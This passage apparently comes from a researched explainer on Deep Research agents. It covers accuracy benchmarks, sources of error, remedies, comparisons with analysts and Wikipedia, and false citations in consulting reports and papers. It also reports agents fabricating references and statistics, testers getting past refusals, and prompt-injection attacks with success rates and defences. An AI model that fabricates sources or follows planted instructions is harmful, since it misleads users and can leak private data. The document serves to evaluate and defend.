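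### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| | What the percentage measures | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | cited claims that the cited page supports | 78.0% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, August–September 2025 | checkable claims that a web search confirms | 76.2% | 76.6% | 58.9% |
| *DRACO*, February 2026 | expected facts that the report states correctly | 51.4% | 54.9% | 67.9% |

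Perplexity ranked first, last and first again among the three products. The 31-point drop in its score and the later recovery don't show that its accuracy changed, because each row divides a different number by a different total. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) separates two such totals, cited claims and all claims. If a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 60, and those sources support 54, then they support 90% of the cited claims but only 54% of all claims.

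An agent can do reasonably well on facts while citing almost nothing. In *DREAM* (2026), the open agent Tongyi Deep Research scored 55 out of 100 for factuality, the second-best result of three. It scored only 1 for citation integrity because it rarely cited sources for its claims.

Scores also depend on which model grades the reports. *DRACO* graded the same reports with three different models, and OpenAI's overall score was 52.1% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 31.7% with GPT-5.2. The order of the Deep Research products stayed the same, so the rankings within a test depend less on the grader than the scores do.

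Of the systems in the table, only *DRACO*'s Perplexity agent has the same central model as a recent product. Even Huang and colleagues, in November 2026, tested the o3 version of OpenAI's agent. The error rates for OpenAI and Google are for the versions people were using in 2025, and current versions may be considerably better.

### Where the errors enter

Zhang and colleagues classified the failures in about 1,000 reports from commercial and open agents. They used five language models to propose categories, then experts labelled samples and refined the definitions, which left 14 types of failure. The most common, at 19% of all failures, was fabrication, where the agent produced professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual basis. Failing to gather enough outside information accounted for 16%, misunderstanding what the user wanted for only 11%, and failing to cross-check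 important or conflicting facts for 9%. These percentages are shares of the failures found, not of the reports.

Fabrication tended to occur alongside poor retrieval, plausibly because the agent invents material when it finds too little to fill a section. But the classification shows only that the two problems occur together.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced individual mistakes through three open systems that divide the work among several agents. For a sentence in the final report, they searched the material that the writing agent had received for supporting passages. If there were none, they concluded that the agent had hallucinated. If there were some, they checked whether the agent had carried over the citations correctly. If it had, they repeated the test on the agent that supplied the passage. The method's verdicts matched human labels on 76%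 of 50 sentences.

Agents that summarised one document at a time were the most reliable, with mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sampled outputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the error rate reached 62% for summaries of several documents and 71% for the research notes based on them. The orchestrator, which directs the other agents and assembles the report, made mistakes in only 31% of its sentences, but 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began there. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults, such as dropping a source or using a note that had none. Such errors are a risk when one agent writes from another's notes, although the commercial products may divide the work differently.

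The systems also failed in different ways. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often invented a statistic and cited a real source for it. Hallucinations made up 95% of its errors. Its citations supported only 7% of the sentences that needed them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, the third system. Even so, TrajectoryKit was competitive with MS-Agent on DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality. ClaimProbe, another evaluation, similarly found omissions and misattributions that stable rubric scores did not reflect. A high overall score is therefore poor evidence that a report's individual claims are sound.

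### Remedies and their measured effects

Hallucinated URLs are the easiest of these errors to fix, because a program can test a URL without understanding the report. Rao and colleagues released a tool, urlhealth, that requests a URL and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. They gave it to three search-augmented models answering 435 questions, so that each could check its citations and replace bad ones before finishing. The share of URLs that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

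The GPT-5.1 result is probably too favourable, since the detailed results also list 1.8% of its final addresses as likely hallucinated. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still bad. Rao and colleagues did not run this experiment on a Deep Research agent, which would have many more addresses to check. A model could also replace an invented address with a working link to a real page that does not support the claim.

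Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the original pages instead of the other agents' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of sentences with full citation support from about 65% to 70%, and report quality barely changed. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Citation precision, which measures how relevant the citations are, rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction.

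ClaimWriter, which targets the claims themselves, cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. The benefit to readers depends on the original rate of hallucinated claims. For example, a fourfold cut would lower a 20% rate to 5%, and a 4% rate to 1%.

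## How do these agents affect professional work, and how can they be misused?

Professionals also make mistakes and leave things out, so an agent's error rate is easier to judge when compared with the human work it might replace. Two tests published in 2026 make this comparison, one for investment research and one for encyclopedia articles.

### Comparisons with professional work

AI researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase built *Deep FinResearch Bench* around 100 reports that two investment firms had written on 25 large American companies, in the weeks before quarterly results. Four Deep Research agents then wrote about the same companies and quarters, with instructions modelled on each firm's reports. GPT-5 graded the quality of the analysis from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In a small trial, it had agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons between reports. These are the results against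 one of the firms:

| | Analysts | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Perplexity | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, 1 to 4 | 2.84 | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| Error in financial forecasts | 17.1% | 21.5% | 23.1% | 27.6% | 17.5% |
| Buy and sell advice right after 3 months | 64.5% | 63.3% | 72.7% | 68.3% | 51.4% |
| Buy and sell advice right after 6 months | 53.3% | 76.9% | 61.9% | 71.8% | 61.8% |

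The analysts wrote deeper and more coherent reports. The agents tended to leave out industry-specific measures and seldom tested how a forecast would change under different assumptions. Grok's overall forecast error was almost as low as the analysts', but only because the analysts' error on free cash flow was 51.9%, compared with 9.5% for Google's agent. On revenue, the analysts' error was 10.6% and the best agent's was 18.7%.

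At six months, all four agents' stock advice had beaten the analysts', but this is weak evidence of skill at picking stocks. The researchers generated the agents' reports after the analysts had published theirs, and in some cases after the companies had announced their results. They told the agents to use only earlier information, and nearly all the sources the agents cited were early enough, but an agent could have read later news without citing it.

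*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that agents wrote in December 2025 with 100 recent Wikipedia entries on the same subjects. The entries all had Good Article status, which requires a review against Wikipedia's quality criteria. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better article on each of 39 criteria for writing, neutrality and breadth. Google's agent won 58% of these comparisons against Wikipedia when it ran on Gemini 3 Pro and 35% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 agent won 31% and Perplexity's won 27%. A Google judge may favour Google's writing, but that would not explain the gap between the two versions of Google's agent.

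The newer version did no better at finding facts, so better writing is weak evidence of better research. It covered 28.8% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles, compared with 30.8% for the older version, the highest of any agent. For an article on parasitic ants, every agent gave the general definitions, but none found precise figures such as gene counts. Missing a Wikipedia fact isn't necessarily a fault, since an article can include other facts that are just as useful. But 7.6% of the newer version's statements contradicted Wikipedia, almost the same as the older version's 7.8%.

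### Time saved and the cost of checking

Both tests grade what an agent produces alone. An employer would also want to know whether an analyst who uses an agent finishes sooner or produces better work. OpenAI says Deep Research "frees up valuable time", and its figure of four hours for the chemistry question is its own estimate. To measure the time saved, researchers could randomly assign professionals to work with or without an agent, time them until the work is ready to use, and have experts grade it without knowing who used one.

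The time spent checking has to be part of that measurement. If *T* is the time the research would take without an agent, the saving is

T − (time to write the request + time to check the report + time to correct it).

The agent's running time matters less than the time needed to check its report, because the user can do something else while it runs. Suppose it takes three minutes to open a cited page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. In the 2025 reports that Rao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41 web addresses and Google's 113. Checking them all would take about two hours for OpenAI's report and more than five and a half for Google's. If the research would have taken four hours by hand, OpenAI's report could still save time, but checking Google's would take longer than doing the research.

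Few people would check every citation, but random spot checks often miss errors. *DeepResearchEval* found that about 6% of the checkable claims in OpenAI's reports were wrong. A reader who checks ten random claims in a report with that error rate has a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of finding at least one wrong claim. It makes more sense to check the claims on which a decision depends, though the reader has to know the subject well enough to identify them.

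Missing evidence takes the most time to check for. Willison (2025), who had some great results with OpenAI's agent, noted that following the references will catch most hallucinations but will not reveal a crucial detail that the agent's searches never found. To find that detail, the reader has to repeat some of the research. A full expert assessment can take even longer. *Deep FinResearch Bench* uses a model for grading because each expert needed tens of hours to grade one investment report.

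An agent is most likely to save time when the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. The GAIA question about the conference paper that did not mention plasmons took the agent many searches, but a person could confirm the answer by opening a few papers. A broad report on a market or a disease is harder to confirm, because the reader also has to judge what belongs in it.

### False citations in published work

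Several large firms have published reports that nobody seems to have checked properly. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, by the AI-detection company GPTZero, examines a report on customer experience and AI agents that the accounting firm KPMG published in October 2025. Only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*. Another 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero judged about half of the report's claims to be false or misattributed.

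GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the Financial Times verified its findings. The Decoder reported that all the organisations named in the report disputed what it said about them. The accounting news site Going Concern reported that KPMG withdrew the report and said it expected staff to validate AI content and check sources.

By then, other articles had repeated some of the report's claims, and AI models were citing the report. A Deep Research agent that finds one of these articles could accurately quote a false claim from it, and the claim would pass a test of whether the cited source supports it.

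Another investigation in the series, also titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*, covered four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. One claimed that the Danish, Saudi, US and Australian governments were using a PwC product, but GPTZero found no public evidence of this. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says another cited a teenager's blog post to support a claim about the bank JPMorgan. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". International Accounting Bulletin reports that the Financial Times verified these findings too, and that EY, another of the four largest accounting firms, had also withdrawn a report after a GPTZero investigation.

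None of these accounts identifies a Deep Research product as the cause. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. One PwC report contained a link with a tag naming ChatGPT as its origin, but the link could have come from either Deep Research or an ordinary chat. The cases are evidence of what happens when firms publish unchecked AI text, whatever tool produced it.

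The same is true of the invented references in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. Some titles would fail to match anyway, for example because of formatting errors or obscure publications, so the paper took the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. In August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a collection of biology preprints, to 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

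The exact number of fabricated references is uncertain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a second audit, published in *The Lancet*, found only 4,046 in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for a single month in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. The *Lancet* team identified individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, but both found a sharp rise from mid-2024. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the *Lancet* team found that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026.

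Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants may have contributed to the rise in bad references. Deep Research products cannot have started it, because Google launched the first one in December 2024, months after the rise began. Moderators, editors and reviewers caught few of the bad references. About 79% of those in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv passed its moderators, and 85% of those in a set of biology preprints remained in the published journal versions. Most affected papers had only a few, so readers cannot avoid the problem by rejecting papers that look careless.

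### Assembling facts about a person

The system card that OpenAI published in February 2025 also covers deliberate misuse, including threats to privacy. A person's phone number, interests and family relationships may each appear on a different website and reveal little alone, but together they can give a detailed picture of the person's life. An agent built to combine scattered sources makes it much easier to assemble that picture.

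OpenAI trained its deep research model to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when the information is online. It also added a blocklist and monitored use. On 55 test cases written by hand, the model scored 0.96 out of 1 for following the company's personal-data policy, compared with 0.69 for a version without the safeguards. If every case counts equally, those scores mean about 2 failures instead of 17. On 200 machine-written cases, the model scored 0.98 with the safeguards and 0.78 without them.

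These scores measure compliance with OpenAI's policy, not how much an agent can reveal by combining facts that the policy allows. External testers also got past some of the model's refusals in other areas of misuse. One used the agent to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

### Prompt injection and private data

With prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. OpenAI says the agent may give a wrong answer, such as recommending the attacker's product, or disclose something the user wanted to keep private.

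OpenAI tested five kinds of attack, with and without images, before and after adding its safeguards:

| | Success rate before | Success rate after | Attempts per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.5% to 4.0% | 0% to 0.5% | 192 to 200 |
| With images | 5.4% to 18.5% | 0% to 2.6% | 27 to 39 |

After the safeguards, one attack succeeded in each row. The image tests were small, though. Even if an attack fails 37 times out of 37, its true success rate could be as high as about 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. All five attacks tried to change the agent's answer, so the table measures only the first harm. To prevent leaks, OpenAI relied on blocking the agent from visiting web addresses it had made up, which an attacker could use to send data out. The company expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

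The possible damage has grown since early 2025, when the agent could disclose only what was in the conversation or in uploaded files. With connected apps, it may have access to a whole mailbox or a company's customer records. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* warns that a hostile web page could lead an agent to disclose such records, and that "no automated filter can catch every case".

The guide recommends connecting only trusted data sources, keeping logs, checking links before anyone opens them, and using a second model to look for leaks. It also suggests splitting the work into two runs, one that searches the public web and another that reads the private data without web access. This gives much stronger protection than a filter, but it makes the agent less useful because it can't search the web for something it finds in a company's files. A person also can't approve each look-up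 in private sources connected through MCP, because OpenAI requires developers to turn off approvals for them. OpenAI's reason is that the agent can only read from these sources.

Newer systems can also take actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that combines Deep Research with a visual browser and connected apps. OpenAI says the general model GPT-6 Astra can research a topic online, fill in forms and update customer records. If such a system follows a planted instruction, it could take a wrong action as well as write a wrong report. The February 2025 test results do not apply to these systems.

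### Dangerous knowledge and persuasion

OpenAI also assessed whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe and rated the risk "medium" overall and in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release, and this was the first model to be rated medium for cybersecurity.

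OpenAI found that its Deep Research model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do so, a capability that would have raised the model's risk rating to high. The released version refused the most sensitive questions. A separate group of experts who tried the model concluded that it would not fully enable an average novice to reproduce such a threat.

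Web access raised the score on an unpublished test of practical laboratory knowledge only slightly, from 68% to 72%. It seemed to help a great deal on hacking exercises, but often because the agent had found published hints or solutions. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate on the professional-level exercises fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the remaining difference from a model without web access was within the margin of error. In these tests, most of the risk came from the underlying model rather than its ability to do research.

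An agent built on a stronger model would need new ratings. In February 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach the high rating for biology soon.

The persuasion rating rested partly on how human raters scored responses to opinions posted on Reddit. A response from the model had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human response. OpenAI argued that the agent was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive and limited to a few queries. People running such a campaign would probably prefer a faster and cheaper model.

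OpenAI at first kept its deep research model out of its API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* quotes the original system card, which linked this decision to unfinished work on persuasion. OpenAI then said the wording was a mistake and the two matters were separate, according to an update from TechCrunch.

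OpenAI later released Deep Research versions of o3 and o4-mini to developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. Developers can automate their requests and pay for what they use, which weakens the argument about query limits, though long runs are still an expensive way to produce propaganda. In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks in its safety framework, as some critics noted in Fortune (2025). The framework therefore no longer requires a persuasion rating for newer models.
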